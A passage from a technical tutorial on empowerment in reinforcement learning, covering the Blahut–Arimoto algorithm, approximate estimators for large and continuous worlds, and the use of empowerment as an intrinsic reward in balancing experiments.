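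The rules of a simulation can also create high scores. Jung and colleagues calculated three-step empowerment in a standard test problem where a taxi picks up a passenger and drives her to a destination. The states that matter for this task had noticeably high empowerment, although nobody had specified the task. This is partly because finishing a trip ends the episode and returns the taxi to the centre of the map, which gives the agent an extra place it can reach.

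### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Counting fails when an action can have several outcomes. Suppose an agent has three actions, and its sensor distinguishes three outcomes, x, y and z:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Action 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The agent can reach three outcomes, but it can't choose z reliably, so its empowerment is less than log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. It is at least one bit, because the agent could use only actions 1 and 2. To find the exact figure, we need the best weights for the three actions.

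Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto independently published a method for finding them in 1972. It rests on writing mutual information as an average of relative entropies, as in the lamp example. An action whose outcomes differ a lot from the average reveals a lot about the agent's choice, so the method gives it more weight. It goes as follows:

1. Give every action the same weight.
2. Use the weights to calculate the average outcome distribution.
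3. For each action a, calculate D(a), the relative entropy of its outcomes from that average.
4. Multiply each action's weight by 2^D(a).
5. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
6. Go back to step 2 and repeat until the weights are good enough.

If the relative entropies are in nats, step 4 uses e in place of 2.

In the example, each action starts with a weight of 1/3. The average chance of x is then (1 + 0 + 1/4)/3, or 5/12. The chance of y is also 5/12, and the chance of z is 1/6. For action 1, the relative entropy is log₂(1 ÷ 5/12), or 1.263 bits, and for action 2 it is the same. For action 3, it is

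¼ log₂(¼ ÷ 5/12) + ¼ log₂(¼ ÷ 5/12) + ½ log₂(½ ÷ 1/6) = 0.424 bits

Step 4 multiplies the first two weights by 2.4 and the third by 1.342. Dividing by the total gives new weights of 0.391, 0.391 and 0.218. Action 3 loses weight because half the time it produces an outcome that another action produces more reliably.

When nothing is random, the method finishes after one pass. It multiplies each script's weight by 1 divided by the chance of its outcome, which makes all the outcomes equally likely. The walker's 61 scripts for staying put would together have the same weight as the one script that takes her four squares north.

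### Knowing when to stop

Each pass also gives a lower and an upper bound on the capacity. The weighted mean of the relative entropies is the mutual information for the current weights. Capacity is the largest mutual information that any weights can reach, so this mean is the lower bound.

The largest relative entropy can't be lower than the capacity. To see why, let p\* be the best weights, q\* the average outcome distribution they produce, and q the current average. If we measure every action's distance from q and average the distances using p\*, we get

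Σₐ p\*(a) D(a) = C + D(q\*‖q)

where C is the capacity. The last term is never negative, so this average is at least C. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so at least one D(a) must be C or more.

On the first pass, the mean is 0.983 bits and the largest relative entropy is 1.263 bits, so the capacity lies between them. Further passes bring the bounds together:

| Pass | Weight of action 1 (and of action 2) | Weight of action 3 | Lower bound | Upper bound |
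|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.983 | 1.263 |
| 2 | 0.391 | 0.218 | 1.061 | 1.167 |
| 3 | 0.417 | 0.166 | 1.081 | 1.125 |
| 4 | 0.429 | 0.142 | 1.086 | 1.106 |
| 5 | 0.435 | 0.130 | 1.087 | 1.097 |
| Limit | 15/34 = 0.441 | 2/17 = 0.118 | 1.087 | 1.087 |

From here, each pass roughly halves the gap, and by the ninth pass it is less than a thousandth of a bit. The natural stopping rule is to stop once the gap falls below a chosen tolerance. *Squeezing the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm for faster convergence* (Yu, 2009) attributes this rule to Blahut and notes that it takes almost no extra work, because each pass calculates the relative entropies anyway.

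Salge and colleagues, in their 2013 survey, and Jung and colleagues suggest stopping when the estimate changes by less than some threshold from one pass to the next. This is riskier than relying on the gap between the bounds, because the estimate may change slowly while still far from the answer. The gap shows how large the error could be.

### What the best weights have in common

With weights of 15/34, 15/34 and 2/17, the average chances of x, y and z are 8/17, 8/17 and 1/17. The relative entropy for action 1 is log₂(17/8), or 1.087 bits. For action 3, it is

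½ log₂(¼ ÷ 8/17) + ½ log₂(½ ÷ 1/17) = log₂(17/8)

which is exactly the same. This holds for any channel. At the best weights, every action in use is equally far from the average outcome distribution, and that distance is the capacity. An action with zero weight may be closer to the average, but never farther away. Fasoulakis, Varsos and Traganitis (2024), in *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm*, give this as a necessary and sufficient condition, so it can be used to check a proposed answer without running the algorithm.

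If one action in use were farther from the average than another, shifting a little weight to it from the other would raise the mutual information, so the weights couldn't be optimal. Conversely, if all the actions in use are equally far from the average and no other action is farther, the mean relative entropy equals the largest. The lower and upper bounds are then equal, so the weights are optimal.

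Suppose we add a fourth action that gives x or y with equal chances. Its relative entropy from the best average is log₂(17/16), or 0.087 bits. This is below 1.087, so its weight should be zero and the agent's empowerment doesn't change. If the algorithm starts from equal weights, the fourth action's weight never reaches zero, but near the limit it halves on every pass.

Action 3 is also noisy, but it is worth using because no other action produces z. If the agent used only actions 1 and 2, z would never occur, so action 3 would be infinitely far from the average. Including it raises the agent's empowerment from 1 to 1.087 bits. Every action needs some starting weight because, as Salge and colleagues warn, the algorithm can't change a weight of zero. Starting action 3 at zero would therefore give an answer of 1 bit.

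The capacity is easier to determine than the weights that attain it. Suppose the lamp panel has one ON button and two OFF buttons. If all three always work, the capacity is one bit, and it is attained by any weights that put half on ON and split the other half between the OFF buttons. If one OFF button, whichever it is, fails once in a million presses, the capacity is still one bit, but the best weights put that whole half on the other OFF button.

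Boche, Schaefer and Poor (2022) prove in *Algorithmic Computability and Approximability of Capacity-Achieving Input Distributions* that an algorithm can calculate the capacity of any finite channel to any accuracy. But no algorithm can find the best weights for every channel, even to within a fixed distance. We can still calculate empowerment, but this result is a reason for caution about reading the weights as a goal prior.

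An exact calculation here is one whose error can be made as small as we like. The faulty panel's 0.531 bits, for example, is a rounded value of 1 − h(0.1), which can't be written out in full as a decimal or a fraction.

### How the cost grows with the horizon

For a horizon of several steps, the algorithm needs a table with one row per script, which we can fill in by chaining the one-step probabilities. In the three-state example by Jung and colleagues, action A leaves the agent in state 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves it to state 2. A never leads back from state 2, so taking A twice leaves the agent in state 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An agent with k actions has kⁿ scripts of n steps, so the table grows quickly with n.

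| Horizon | Scripts with five actions | Squares within reach on an open grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 5 | 5 |
| 5 steps | 3,125 | 61 |
| 10 steps | 9,765,625 | 221 |
| 15 steps | about 30.5 billion | 481 |

If nothing is random, we don't have to list the scripts. We can find the states the agent can reach in one step, then all the states it can reach from those in one more, and so on. On the open grid, the agent can reach only 221 squares in ten steps. Noise rules out this shortcut, because two scripts may lead to the same squares with different probabilities. If the walker sometimes slipped, a full ten-step table covering just those squares would have about 2.2 billion entries, and the algorithm would go through all of them on every pass.

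The number of passes is usually less of a problem. As Fasoulakis and colleagues explain, the classical analysis guarantees an error below ε after about log(m)/ε passes, where m is the number of scripts. For 3,125 scripts and an error of 0.01 bits, that is about 1,160 passes. They argue that even the worst case needs far fewer, because the error shrinks exponentially until it is within any fixed tolerance.

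The algorithm is slowest when different actions have largely overlapping outcomes. Yu tested it on 100 randomly generated channels with two actions and eight outcomes, and it sometimes took hundreds of passes to narrow the gap to 10⁻⁸ nats. A modified version, which in effect subtracts the part of the outcome distributions that the actions share, never needed more than 16 passes, though the table it works from is just as long.

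Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, ran into this limit in a world of only 25 cells. Their agent loses energy at every step and dies if it runs out. Food comes and goes at random in two opposite corners, and the agent only finds out whether a corner has food when it gets there. The agent's situation therefore includes its position, energy and beliefs about the food, which makes about 94,000 combinations. For each one, they listed all 3,125 five-step scripts and ran the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which typically took about 50 passes.

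Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared empowerment with two other drives that don't depend on a task-specific reward. Under those drives, the value of a state depends on the values of the states that can follow it, so a program can pass values from state to state and look about 100 steps ahead. Empowerment has no such recursive form, so the program has to start afresh for every state. The researchers judged that a ten-step horizon would take too much computation, and they used five steps. The two corners with food are eight moves apart, so an agent at one of them couldn't take the other into account. It stayed near one food source, which the researchers attribute to the short horizon. Their comparison therefore partly reflects the difference between looking five steps ahead and about 100.

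With five actions, each extra step multiplies the number of scripts by five, so a computer a thousand times as fast would add only about four steps to the horizon. Researchers have to approximate empowerment for much longer horizons.

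## Estimating empowerment in large and continuous worlds

A program can look further ahead by trying only some of the scripts. If nothing in the world is random, it can pick scripts at random, count the different outcomes and take the logarithm of that count. Salge and colleagues worked out how many outcomes this misses. If a random script leads to some outcome with probability p, then trying m scripts will produce it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. Suppose an agent has ten outcomes within reach, and 91% of its scripts lead to one of them while 1% lead to each of the others. A hundred random scripts will produce about 6.7 different outcomes on average, which gives an estimate of about 2.7 bits when the agent's empowerment is 3.32 bits. The estimate can't be too high, but it falls furthest short where the agent needs an exact sequence of actions to do something unusual.

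Counting outcomes doesn't work when they vary continuously, because almost every script leads to a different outcome. Researchers usually either replace such a world with a simpler one whose capacity they can calculate, or keep the world and find only a lower bound on its capacity.

### The linear-Gaussian approximation

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, point out that nobody knows the capacity of continuous channels in general, only of a few special cases. One of these is a channel whose output is proportional to its input, plus Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. Most worlds aren't like this, but if an agent's actions are small enough, their effects are roughly proportional to their strength. The approximation works like this:

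1. Work out where the agent would end up after n steps if it did nothing.
2. Calculate how far each small action, at each step, would shift that end state per unit of strength. These numbers form the *sensitivity matrix*, with a row for each component of the state and a column for each action.
3. Drop the rows for anything that doesn't count as part of the outcome.
4. Add noise of a stated size to the outcome, so that the capacity is finite.
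5. Find the capacity of the resulting channel, given a limit on the total power of the actions.

Suppose a trolley moves two metres for each unit of effort that goes into pushing it forward, but only half a metre for each unit that goes into pushing it sideways. The numbers 2 and 0.5 are the *singular values* of its sensitivity matrix. In general, each singular value belongs to a pattern of actions, such as "push left, then right", and gives the distance that one unit of this pattern moves the outcome. The patterns move the outcome in directions at right angles to one another, so we can treat each one as a separate channel. If sᵢ is a singular value, σ² is the variance of the noise and Pᵢ is the power the agent puts into pattern i (the average square of its strength), the capacity is

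C = max Σᵢ ½ log₂(1 + sᵢ²Pᵢ/σ²), where the Pᵢ add up to P

The best way to divide the power is called *water-filling*, because it works like pouring water into a tank with a stepped floor. The floor under each direction has height σ²/sᵢ², and the depth of the water above it is the power that direction should get. If the noise variance is 1, the floor is 0.25 high for forward pushes and 4 high for sideways ones. One unit of power fills the tank to a level of 1.25, so sideways pushes get none. Ten units fill it to 7.125, so both directions get some.

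| Total power | Power forward | Power sideways | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.16 bits |
| 3.75 | 3.75 | 0 | 2.00 bits |
| 10 | 6.875 | 3.125 | 2.83 bits |

With one unit of power, splitting it evenly would give 0.88 bits instead of 1.16. With ten units, an even split would give 2.78 bits instead of 2.83, so how the power is divided matters most when the agent has little power.

The limit on power can also change which of two states scores higher. Suppose the trolley is on another floor, where it moves 1.2 metres per unit of effort in both directions. With one unit of power it has 0.78 bits there, less than the 1.16 it has on the original floor. With ten units it has 3.04 bits, more than the original 2.83. An agent with little power does best with one very responsive direction, while a stronger agent can use both directions.

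This matters for a shortcut in *C-STEP* (2026), which deals with worlds where nothing is random. *C-STEP* adds a little noise to the outcome and shows that the capacity is the largest possible *differential entropy* of the outcome (the version of entropy for continuous quantities), minus a term that depends only on the noise. That term is the same in every state, so *C-STEP* drops it and ranks states by differential entropy. The derivation assumes that the outcome is a single number. Applied to the trolleys, the shortcut always ranks the second one first, because the product of its singular values is larger (1.44 against 1). This order is right only when the noise is small compared with what the agent can do.

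The great advantage of the linear-Gaussian method is that it takes little computation. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) calculates the empowerment of a motorised pendulum half a second ahead in steps of a thousandth of a second. Even with only two settings for the motor, there would be 2⁵⁰⁰ scripts to list. The sensitivity matrix has just 500 columns, one for each step, and two rows, for the pendulum's angle and speed. The paper's formula is in nats. It also leaves the singular values unsquared, so taken literally it would give the first trolley 0.79 bits at power 1 instead of 1.16.

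When there are several agents, each agent's pushes add to the noise in the others' outcomes. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* therefore water-fills for one agent at a time, holding the others' probing distributions fixed, and repeats this until the distributions stop changing. The computation in each round grows with the square of the number of agents. But in the flock of 125 agents, the average influence of one agent on another fell from about 10⁻⁴ for nearby pairs to about 10⁻¹⁷ for the most distant ones, so a program could ignore most pairs.

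### Empowerment and sensitivity

Tiomkin and colleagues also used the approximation to explain why some states have high empowerment. An action has an immediate effect, which every later step magnifies or shrinks. The numbers in the sensitivity matrix come from multiplying the immediate effect by these later changes.

Suppose an object sits near a resting point. At each step, its distance from that point is multiplied by k, and then the agent adds a small push. If k is 2, the first of three pushes has been multiplied by 4 by the end, the second by 2 and the third by 1. The outcome is a single number, so there is one singular value, whose square is 4² + 2² + 1² = 21. With a power of 1 and a noise variance of 1, empowerment is ½ log₂ 22, or 2.23 bits. If k is 1, the pushes simply add up and empowerment is 1 bit. If k is ½, the object tends to return to the resting point and empowerment is 0.60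 bits.

An upright pendulum is like the first case, because once it leans a little, gravity makes it lean more. For a hanging pendulum, gravity works against any push. In Tiomkin and colleagues' calculations, the upright position had the highest empowerment, though nobody had set it as a goal. The same was true of a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint.

*Lyapunov exponents* measure how fast small disturbances grow or shrink over time. When k is 2, each extra step doubles the effect of the first push, which eventually adds about one bit per step to the agent's empowerment. Tiomkin and colleagues show that if we count only one action and look at its effect in the distant future, the sensitivity matrix gives the Lyapunov exponents for the directions in which the agent can push. Instability in other directions, even if extreme, adds nothing to the agent's empowerment.

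The explanation depends on where the noise enters. Suppose a random disturbance of variance v is added to each push, and the final reading has no noise. The later steps then magnify the disturbances exactly as much as the pushes, so k cancels out, and with power P the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + P/v). The upright and hanging pendulums would then have the same empowerment. Tiomkin and colleagues accordingly say that comparing states requires noise in the observation. High sensitivity means high empowerment when the agent's main difficulty is noise in reading the result, but much less so when it is disturbances along the way.

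### Where the approximation fails

Tiomkin and colleagues assume that the agent is weak. They consider this the interesting case, since a strong enough agent can force any outcome. But over a long horizon, even a weak agent's actions can have large effects. If k is 2, the effect of the first push after 20 steps is more than half a million times its original size. The formula keeps adding one bit per step, although a real pendulum can't swing beyond a full circle.

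The approximation can also miss influence altogether. Suppose a heavy box stays put until an agent pushes it with more than five units of force. A very small push does nothing, so the sensitivity and the resulting estimate are both zero, however strong the agent is. Picking up a key or flipping a switch causes the same problem, because the effect comes all at once.

Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, measure sensitivity around a planned sequence of actions instead of around doing nothing. If the plan is to push the box with six units of force, pushing slightly harder or more gently changes the outcome, so the estimate is no longer zero. Their program tries many plans and keeps improving its current one. The definition of empowerment already lets us centre a probing distribution on any actions the agent can take, so the method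 is mainly a wider search for the same quantity.

Chung and colleagues tested their method on a simulated hopping robot that had fallen over. The older method's empowerment estimates fluctuated and fell to a low value, while the new method's were smooth and stable. But each method also controlled the robot, so the two sets of estimates come from different movements. The older method's low estimates may be partly correct for a robot that was still lying on the ground.

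### Guessing the action from its result

If an agent has a lot of influence, someone who sees the result should be able to work out what the agent did. We can turn this into a lower bound on empowerment. Mutual information is symmetric, so we can write it as the uncertainty about the action before seeing the result, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

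The second term is the average of −log₂ p(a | s′, s), where p(a | s′, s) is the true probability that the agent took action a, given where it started and ended up. We usually don't know this probability, but we can train a neural network to guess it. Call the guess q(a | s′, s). Averaged over actions and results, the difference between the two logarithms is a relative entropy, which can't be negative:

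E[log₂ p(a | s′, s)] − E[log₂ q(a | s′, s)] = E[D(p‖q)] ≥ 0

Replacing p with q therefore can't raise the total:

I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[log₂ q(a | s′, s)]

This is the *variational lower bound*. Its gap is E[D(p‖q)], the average relative entropy between the true probabilities p and the guess q, so the bound is exact when q matches p. An agent can estimate the right-hand side without knowing the transition probabilities, by acting, observing the outcomes and averaging the logarithms.

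Suppose the person tosses a coin to choose a button on the panel whose lamp is wrong 10% of the time. If the lamp is lit, the chance that she pressed ON is 0.9. The table gives the bound for four guesses, each of which treats light and dark the same way.

| Probability that q gives to the matching button | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 0.6 | 0.20 bits |
| 0.9 (correct) | 0.53 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.32 bits |

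An overconfident guess can lower the bound as much as a vague one, and a guess of 0.9999 would make the bound negative. The panel is the same throughout.

### Mohamed and Rezende's algorithm

In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) used this bound, which they credit to Barber and Agakov, to estimate empowerment from images. One neural network condenses the images of the starting and final states into short lists of numbers. The algorithm then alternates between improving the guess and the probing distribution.

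It trains q on the agent's past experience to improve the guess. Given the first and last images, q predicts the script one action at a time, so it doesn't need a separate output for each script.

The program improves the probing distribution by giving more weight to scripts that q can identify from their results. In the basic version, a script's weight is proportional to 2^u(a), where u(a) is the average of log₂ q(a | s′, s) over the results of script a. If q is exactly right, this is the same update as in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Making the weights add up to 1 would again require a sum over every script, so Mohamed and Rezende train another network to approximate the weights, along with an output that estimates the logarithm of the sum. That output is the empowerment estimate. After training, the program can score a new state by running the networks once. Mohamed and Rezende also limit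 the entropy of the probing distribution, because with continuous actions its spread might otherwise grow without bound.

The work needed to score a state grows in proportion to the number of steps and actions, instead of exponentially with the horizon. This doesn't count the experience needed for training, which may be considerable. Mohamed and Rezende also tried running a version of Blahut–Arimoto on a fixed random sample of scripts, but they found this less efficient, and doubling the sample quadruples the work.

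They compared their estimates with exact values in three small worlds: a large room, a cross-shaped room and a pair of connected rooms. Each had at most 400 states, and the horizon was five steps. The exact calculation used the states, while the new algorithm received only images of 20 by 20 pixels. Both methods gave their highest scores in the same places, such as the middle of the large room and near the doors between the two rooms. For the pair of rooms, the correlation with the exact values was 1.00 and R² was 0.90. R² would equal the square of the correlation if it came from a best-fitting line, so here it presumably measures how closely the estimates match the exact values themselves. If so, the estimates followed the pattern of the exact values almost perfectly but differed somewhat in size, as one would expect from a lower bound.

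These were easy cases, since nothing in the rooms moved except the agent. In rooms with boxes, the algorithm gave low scores around a fixed box and high scores near a movable one, which agrees with earlier work. But in more complicated worlds, Mohamed and Rezende had no exact values for comparison, so they mostly judged the estimates by whether the agent behaved sensibly. They also say that working from images avoids having to choose how to represent the state, but someone still has to choose the camera, and that choice determines which differences the agent can see.

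### Later estimators

Zhao and colleagues argue that variational bounds need a lot of data, are often unstable in training and may be biased. Their alternative, *Latent Gaussian Channel Empowerment*, learns the linear-Gaussian channel from experience. Neural networks translate states and scripts into codes, and another network produces a sensitivity matrix for each starting code. All the networks are trained together so that the matrix times the script's code predicts the code of the final state. The program then finds the matrix's singular values and uses water-filling as before. The method doesn't need a formula for the world and can take images as input.

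Zhao and colleagues report that their method needed less data and trained more reliably than the lower-bound methods. Those methods found the correct pattern of empowerment in simple systems but failed in more complicated ones. Zhao and colleagues judged the results partly by checking whether estimated empowerment was highest at a point of unstable balance, such as an upright pendulum. This is a reasonable check on where the peak is, but it doesn't test whether the number of bits is right.

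The estimator is described as unbiased, which is true only if the coded world really is a linear-Gaussian channel. The noise is also measured in the units of the codes instead of in metres or degrees. If the network spread its codes twice as far apart, the same amount of noise would give a higher capacity. This makes the capacity in bits hard to interpret or to compare between two training runs.

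Another approach is to predict the result from the action. Kobayashi (2026), in *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*, trains one model to predict the next state from the current state and action, and another to predict it from the current state alone. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities these models give to a next state, an action's score is

ln(p₁/p₂) + p₂/p₁ − 1

The first term measures how much more likely the action makes that next state. It can be negative for a single result, but the other two terms prevent the total from being negative. If the program drew its results at random from the first model, those two terms would average to zero. Kobayashi uses the first model's mean prediction instead, which makes the score steadier but no longer guarantees that the two terms average to zero.

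The calculation is quick enough for a robot to run on many candidate actions before each move. But it covers only one step, and it measures how far one action's result differs from what usually happens under the agent's current behaviour. It doesn't search for the probing distribution, so the score is closer to one of the relative entropies that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm computes than to the capacity.

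### How estimates go wrong

A lower bound can be low because the agent has little influence or because q guesses poorly. Suppose two rooms each have 16 buttons and 16 lamps. In the first, each button lights the lamp above it. In the second, each button still lights its own lamp, but the wiring is scrambled. The agent has 4 bits of empowerment in both rooms. But if q has learned only the first room's wiring and guesses at random in the scrambled room, the bound is 4 bits in the first room and 0 in the second. An agent rewarded with this bound would go where the wiring is easy to learn.

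The error can also sustain itself. Mohamed and Rezende's algorithm gives less weight to scripts that q can't recognise. If the agent then tries those scripts less often, q gets fewer examples of them to learn from.

The probing distribution can also cause underestimates. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "on-policy empowerment" for the mutual information under the agent's current behaviour policy, and notes that this can't exceed the true empowerment. It may be much lower. As an agent learns a task, it usually acts less randomly, so its on-policy empowerment can fall even though it can still do everything it could before.

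Errors in a learned model of the world can make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose an agent presses each button of the randomly flickering lamp once and assumes that each button always does what it did that time. Half the time, the lamp will do different things after the two presses, and the agent will conclude that it has one bit of empowerment. Its estimate is therefore half a bit on average, although its true empowerment is zero. Small errors can also build up over a long horizon. In the example with the object near a resting point, a model with k = 2.1 instead of 2 overestimates the agent's empowerment by about 0.6 bits after ten steps.

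The model can also hide influence. Salge and colleagues warn that an agent may mistake a place it hasn't explored for one where results are random. It will expect little empowerment there and stay away, so it may never discover its mistake. Kobayashi mentions the opposite danger, that errors in the model may draw the agent towards states where its actions increase uncertainty. That could be useful for exploring, but not for measuring how much the agent can do.

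### Checking an estimate

The most direct check is to run the same program on a small world where we can calculate the answer. We can start with the three-action channel from the previous section, which has a capacity of 1.087 bits. If the program returns 0.983, it has probably left all three actions with equal weight, and if it returns 1, it has probably dropped the noisy action. It should return zero for the flickering lamp. The tests should also include some moving objects and random events, since an estimator that works without them may not work with them.

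*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), for example, compares its learned estimates with values calculated from counts of how often each action led to each state. These counts need plenty of data to avoid the problem faced by the agent that pressed each button only once.

For a variational bound, we can next change q by training a larger network, training for longer or starting again from different random settings. If the scores rise by about the same amount everywhere, the ranking of the states is probably sound. If they rise a lot in some states but not in others, the old ranking partly reflected where q predicted poorly. We should compute the averages from experience that q hasn't trained on, because a network that has memorised its examples can recognise every script in them. The estimate is then too high and is no longer a lower bound.

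With an upper bound, we would know the most that a better q could add. Empowerment can't exceed log₂ of the number of scripts or log₂ of the number of distinguishable outcomes. The argument behind the stopping rule for Blahut–Arimoto gives a tighter bound. For any distribution over outcomes, we can measure the relative entropy of each script's results from it, and the largest of these values can't be below the capacity. At the faulty panel, a reference distribution that gives light a probability of 60% yields an upper bound of 0.79 bits. Together with the poor guess of 0.6 from the earlier table, this puts the capacity between 0.20 and 0.79 bits. With the correct choices, both bounds equal 0.531 bits.

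Computing this upper bound is harder in a large world, because we need the outcome probabilities and the largest value over all the scripts. If a search misses the script with the largest value, the result may be too low to be an upper bound. If the probabilities come from a learned model, the bound applies to the model's world, which may differ from the real one.

To check a linear-Gaussian estimate, we can simulate actions at the strengths the agent would use and see whether the final states are where the sensitivity matrix predicts. Tiomkin and colleagues repeated their calculation with shorter and shorter time steps, and the estimate converged. That rules out an error from the step size, but not from treating the effects as proportional to the actions. For a learned world model, we can train several copies on separate sets of experience. Where their estimates disagree, the agent needs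 more data before anyone relies on its score.

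## Using empowerment as a reward in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that bring it more reward. Somebody usually writes a reward function for the task, but empowerment can be the reward instead. The agent then gets the most reward in states from which it could do many different things. Training involves two optimisations, one to estimate a state's empowerment and one to choose actions that lead to states with more of it.

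### Scoring a state and moving towards it

In a closed five-by-five room, a walker with a horizon of two steps can reach 13 cells from the centre but only 6 from a corner, so her empowerment is 3.70 bits at the centre and 2.58 bits in the corner. The probing distribution at the centre gives all 13 cells equal weight. She would wander about the room if she used that distribution to decide where to go, but would walk to the centre and stay there if she sought empowerment.

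Leibfried, Pascual-Diaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, treat both as possible ways to use empowerment but stress that they are different. The lamp panel shows how different. One way to reward the person is to pay her, for each press,

log₂ [p(a | s′, s) / π(a | s)]

where π(a | s) is the probability that her behaviour policy chose that button and p(a | s′, s) is the probability that she pressed it, given what the lamp did. If the panel always works and she tosses a coin, each press earns log₂(1/0.5), or one bit. If she always presses ON, each press earns log₂(1/1), or nothing. The other way is to pay her the empowerment of the state she reaches. She then earns one bit per step even if she never touches the panel. So one scheme rewards her for using her influence, and the other for having it.

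A state's empowerment doesn't depend on the agent's policy. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* points out that training can therefore only bring the agent's behaviour closer to the capacity of its current state, lead the agent to states with more capacity, or both. "Maximising empowerment" can mean any of these.

### The training loop

When the reward is the empowerment of the next state, training goes as follows:

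1. The agent observes its state s, takes an action a from its behaviour policy and observes the next state s′.
2. It stores this experience and uses it to improve its model of the world.
3. Starting from s′, the program searches for the probing distribution and so estimates E(s′). With a world model, this happens in simulation, and the agent doesn't carry out the scripts.
4. The agent receives the reward αR(s, a) + βE(s′). R is the reward for the task, if there is one, and α and β set how much each part counts.
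5. The program adjusts the behaviour policy to increase the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.
6. The agent returns to step 1.

The estimates in step 3 change as the model improves, so the same state may earn different rewards early and late in training. Kobayashi adds that changing β has a delayed effect, because the agent first has to relearn how valuable each state is.

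Some agents skip step 5 and move to whichever neighbouring state has the most empowerment, but they can get stuck. Suppose a small room gives 3 bits of empowerment per step, and a passage that takes two steps at 1 bit each leads to a large room that gives 5 bits per step. An agent that only compares neighbouring states never enters the passage. An agent that plans ahead will leave the small room if γ = 0.9, because the discounted total is 42.4 bits for leaving and 30 for staying. With γ = 0.5, it will stay, because the totals are 4 bits for leaving and 6 for staying. γ determines how far ahead the agent plans and is separate from the horizon, which determines what influence counts at each state.

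Leibfried and colleagues avoid long scripts of actions by measuring influence over just one step and using a discounted sum to account for later steps. In their test world of two connected rooms, the highest values were in the middle of each room and at the door between them, much as they would be with longer scripts.

Adding up one-step scores can miss influence that needs several actions together. An example in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* works like a lamp with two buttons. A person presses twice, and the lamp lights only if she presses a different button each time. If she chooses each button by tossing a coin and nothing records the first press, neither press alone gives any information about the lamp. Both one-step scores are zero, although her two-step empowerment is one bit.

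### Balancing without a target

The best-known results come from *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, whose experiments date from 2010. In the first, a pole hung from a motor whose maximum torque was about half of what it would take to hold the pole out horizontally, so the agent had to swing the pole back and forth to build up enough speed to lift it. The agent had five motor settings and a horizon of three steps, which gives 125 scripts. At each moment, the program predicted where each setting would lead, calculated the empowerment there, and chose the setting with the highest value.

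The agent swung the pole up and kept it balanced for the rest of the 20-second run, although nobody had told it to raise the pole. Jung and colleagues found that its movement was nearly the same as the best possible solution for a controller whose explicit goal was to get the pole upright as fast as possible.

The second system was a simulated bicycle. Its rider could lean or turn the handlebars, and the program held each choice for four simulation steps. Three choices covered 12 steps with 125 scripts, whereas choosing separately at every step would have required 244 million. The agent kept the bicycle up for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions. In many of the other cases, no rider could have prevented the fall. One failure was due to sampling error. The agent recovered when the bicycle started upright and tipping one way at 20 degrees per second, but not when it tipped the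 other way at the same speed. In a rerun with more samples, it recovered from both.

The third was an acrobot, a two-part robot that resembles a gymnast on a high bar who can only bend at the hips. With a five-step horizon, it swung itself up and held a handstand. Its three actions were full force in either direction and a "balance" action that the researchers took from a standard controller designed for the handstand. The balance action can't raise the robot from a hanging position, so the swing-up is real evidence for empowerment. The balancing is weaker evidence, because choosing the balance action every time would have been enough once the robot was near the top.

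Upright positions have high empowerment because gravity magnifies small pushes there. The bicycle simulation also counts a lean of more than 12 degrees as a fall, after which no action has any effect, so empowerment drops to zero. Jung and colleagues describe all of these as tasks of staying "alive". They suggest that empowerment changes smoothly in such systems, so even an agent that looks only a short way ahead can tell which direction is safer.

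The researchers also tested an agent that had to learn how the pole moves. Where its predictions were uncertain, the program raised the score towards the largest possible value, which encouraged the agent to try those actions. The agent settled into steady behaviour after 3 episodes of 500 steps. RMAX, an algorithm with the goal of reaching the upright position, explored unvisited states first and needed 23 to 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the possible states. RMAX performed somewhat better in the end.

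The difference in speed is weak evidence about empowerment itself, because the empowerment agent used a model that could generalise from one state to similar ones, while RMAX had to try each action in almost every cell of its grid. RMAX also had to find out where the reward was.

The three systems show that one formula can produce useful behaviour in quite different bodies without a reward function. But engineers choose balancing as a task because the upright position is special, and empowerment is high there for much the same physical reasons. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that an agent seeking empowerment would fail if asked to hold the pole at an oblique angle or reach an arbitrary cell in a maze.

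The researchers also tuned the method for each system, looking for the shortest horizon that produced the desired effect and choosing the noise level by trial and error. With too little noise, every script seems to have a distinct result and all states score close to the maximum, while too much noise makes the results hard to tell apart. So although the researchers didn't specify a target, they knew what outcome they wanted when they chose these settings.

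### Adding empowerment to a task's reward

Most later work keeps the task's reward and uses empowerment to help the agent find it. Leibfried and colleagues tried two versions. In one, a single policy is trained both to earn the task's reward and to choose actions that can be identified from their results. In the other, a separate policy is trained for empowerment, and the information it achieves in each state becomes a bonus for the agent that does the task. That bonus can be lower than the state's true empowerment, since the separate policy may give up some information now to reach better states later.

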